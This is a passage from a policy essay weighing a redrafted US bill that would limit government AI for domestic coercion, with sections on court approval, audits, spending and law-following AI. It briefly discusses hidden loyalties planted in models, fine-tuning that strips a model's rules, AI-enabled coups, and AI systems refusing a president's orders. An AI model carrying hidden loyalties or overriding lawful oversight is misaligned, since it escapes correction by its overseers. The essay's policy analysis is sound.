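> 7. A supplier that helps without seeing an approval is liable to the people affected. No agency may penalise a supplier for refusing to help without one.
> 8. No agency may spend money from any source on a use that lacks a current approval. Authority to spend on approved uses ends each 30 September unless Congress renews it by name.
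> 9. Section 3 and all approvals under it expire after three years, or at once if a court strikes down section 5 or 6. Section 2 does not expire. Any later exception to it expires after 180 days unless Congress expressly provides otherwise.

The department in the example could no longer avoid the rule by calling its system a pilot or by having an agent approve each name. It would need a court's approval before using the system, and the court could not approve one that selected people for protesting. Each of these changes also has a drawback.

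The broad definitions would cover much useful police work. FBI software already assesses thousands of calls to its tip line each day for threat and credibility, as Rozenshtein notes, and some of that software might need the court's approval. Congress could exempt low-risk tools, but each exemption would give lawyers another term to interpret too broadly. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which appears in the bills by Slotkin and Gillibrand and in the Senate committee's text, shows the danger of vague terms. It comes from a Pentagon directive and has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee tried to make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and regain manual control.

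Approval before use takes time and requires judges to understand the systems. Approving a system is also like approving the yearly certifications under Section 702, which leave agency staff to choose each target. Agents would therefore still need ordinary warrants wherever the law now requires them. Gillibrand's bill lets the Pentagon give notice 48 hours after first use in extraordinary circumstances. The redraft's 48-hour exception is stricter, but an agency might still claim an emergency every time.

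Publishing legal opinions could reveal methods, and lawyers might respond by giving advice orally. Section 4 is also hard on a junior agent who follows a secret opinion in good faith. A publication deadline may not be enough by itself, as the delay over the FISA court's March 2026 ruling shows.

If all three branches had auditors, a president could not stop every audit by dismissing one person. He can remove the inspector general, and his nominee may soon run the Government Accountability Office, but he could not dismiss the court's expert. The drawbacks are duplicated work and a higher risk of leaks, since more people would have access to a powerful system. Auditors also need staff. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's testing office to check autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

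The right to sue depends on the duty to notify, because people cannot sue over a list they don't know about. Congress can create a right to sue, but it cannot waive the Constitution's requirement of a concrete injury, so a person whom the system only ranked might still lose. Section 6 names the United States as a party that can be sued because FISA does not, and the Al-Haramain charity's lawyers lost their damages as a result. Notification could also warn real criminals, and the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege.

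Section 8 covers money "from any source" because Reagan's staff funded the Contras with foreign donations. But if Congress missed the September deadline because of an unrelated dispute, lawful tools would stop too, including one being used to help find a kidnapped child. Any faction willing to risk that would gain leverage over the whole government.

Under Section 9, the power would expire but the protection would remain. This is meant to avoid a repeat of June 2026, when a protection for Americans abroad lapsed with Section 702 but the collection continued. Gillibrand's bill treats autonomous weapons outside its exceptions in a similar way. Congress would have to approve each such weapon by joint resolution, and the approval would lapse after three years while the general ban continued. The drawback is a recurring fight over renewal, in which the executive can also ask for wider powers.

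A later Congress can always add a permanent exception. The 180-day rule only makes its members say openly that they want the exception to be permanent.

The redraft would be weakest against a president who openly ignored all of it. That president would still need officials to make unlawful payments and suppliers to risk damages, and some might refuse. If enough of them obeyed the president, Congress would be left with appropriations, oversight and impeachment, which War on the Rocks lists as its remaining tools.

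### Where the comparison with the 1970s breaks down

The Watergate-era laws could forbid an FBI agent to do something and punish him if he did, but they could not make him unable to do it. A developer can at least try to train an AI system to refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan contrast such "law-following" systems with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that helped the person they served. They propose that Congress pay for government AI agents only if the agency first proves, by a method Congress specifies, that they obey core laws such as the Constitution and criminal statutes.

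Punishment is a weak check on officials, who may have legal immunity or receive a pardon. It would be an even weaker check on software, which prison and disgrace cannot deter. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, therefore think limits built into the software matter most in government.

But someone has to decide what the law means. If the systems accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, one secret memorandum could change the behaviour of every copy at once. In 2004, by contrast, Justice Department lawyers could read Yoo's opinions, disagree and threaten to resign. The systems could instead follow a committee's interpretation, but Forethought warns that if they deferred to it completely, the committee could stage a coup. Workshop participants also worried that the systems would be too obedient, since legislators write many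 rules expecting that officials will not enforce every violation.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also notes that some conduct is harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it on a huge scale. Lawmakers who allowed police officers to watch a march from the pavement may never have considered a system that identifies everyone at every march. An AI system could therefore obey existing law perfectly and still do a lot of damage.

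Software is also easier to change than an agency. Attorneys general loosened the FBI's rules over decades, and thousands of agents had to learn each new version. An engineer can train a model further, which is called fine-tuning, without telling the people who use it. Fine-tuning can undo a model's rules, and technical staff often fine-tune models in ordinary research.

Developers can detect secret changes to a finished model by computing its digital fingerprint and storing copies in several places. If anyone alters the model, the fingerprint no longer matches. But that check would not find a hidden loyalty that was there from the start, and Forethought expects such loyalties to be very hard to detect. Frequent updates would also cause repeated arguments over what counts as a "significant" change under section 3, like those over "hostilities".

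In the 1970s the agencies did most of the spying themselves, even when telegraph companies supplied the messages. Private developers now build much of the capability, so they can refuse a use before it begins. When Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon replied that its own guidelines already prohibited such uses, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

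Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label, but the appeals court in Washington declined to pause it. Section 7 of the redraft would protect a company in that position only if it refused a use that lacked approval.

A company also loses its power to refuse once the government has its own copy of a model. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have prevented this, because anyone can download the model. Cutting off money would also have less effect than it does on bombing, which requires fuel, crews and new bombs. An agency that already has the model and the computers can keep running it quite cheaply.

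The specimen clause binds only agencies and their suppliers, but the danger may come from company leaders. Congress would need separate rules for developers, such as outside audits and security controls that even a chief executive could not bypass. These rules would avoid the constitutional problem of a president's control over his own officials, so they may be easier to defend in court than limits on the president.

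### Legitimate defence and presidential control

Getting a court's approval takes longer than many attacks. Rozenshtein imagines American systems detecting a foreign AI as it probes the country's electricity grid, then disabling the attacker's networks within three minutes. He uses the example to show that Congress would learn of the operation too late, but it also supports an argument against requiring a judge's approval first, because the delay could leave the country exposed. A rival such as China might also not accept a similar rule.

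The specimen clause mostly avoids this because it covers coercion of people inside the United States and the court approves a system in advance, not each action. Gillibrand's bill similarly exempts defensive cyber operations from its limits on analysing Americans. An attack by people already in the country would be a harder case. The agency could use the 48-hour exception, but it might hesitate if it was unsure whether the danger was immediate enough.

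A rule against concentrating control over military AI would affect defence more directly. On 3 December the Pentagon published a schedule for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, which would make a coup harder but might also slow the response to an attack. It acknowledges that overcautious rules are burdensome and easier for someone seeking power to remove, which is a good reason to keep the limits narrow.

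Defenders of presidential power would object that section 3 puts judges in charge of how an elected president enforces the law. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* supports them. An AI system that refused the president's orders would also give some of his control to whoever trained it, perhaps an unelected private company. Rozenshtein answers that disagreement and delay inside the bureaucracy protect the public, and that perfect presidential control would be "a recipe for autocracy". His answer is persuasive for unlawful orders, but less so for lawful orders that officials dislike.

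O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether requiring AI to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not, but want those arguments strengthened before the present Supreme Court hears a case on the question. The rule on legal opinions and the court's power to approve systems are probably the parts of the redraft most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The spending limit is safer because the Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending.

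Congress can also plan for the possibility that a court strikes down part of the law. When the Supreme Court struck down the House's veto over deportation decisions in *Chadha*, the attorney general kept the power that the veto had checked. Under section 9, the government would lose its permission to use AI for domestic coercion if a court struck down the audits or the right to sue. A president would then have less to gain from challenging either safeguard, although a successful challenge by someone else could suddenly shut down useful systems.
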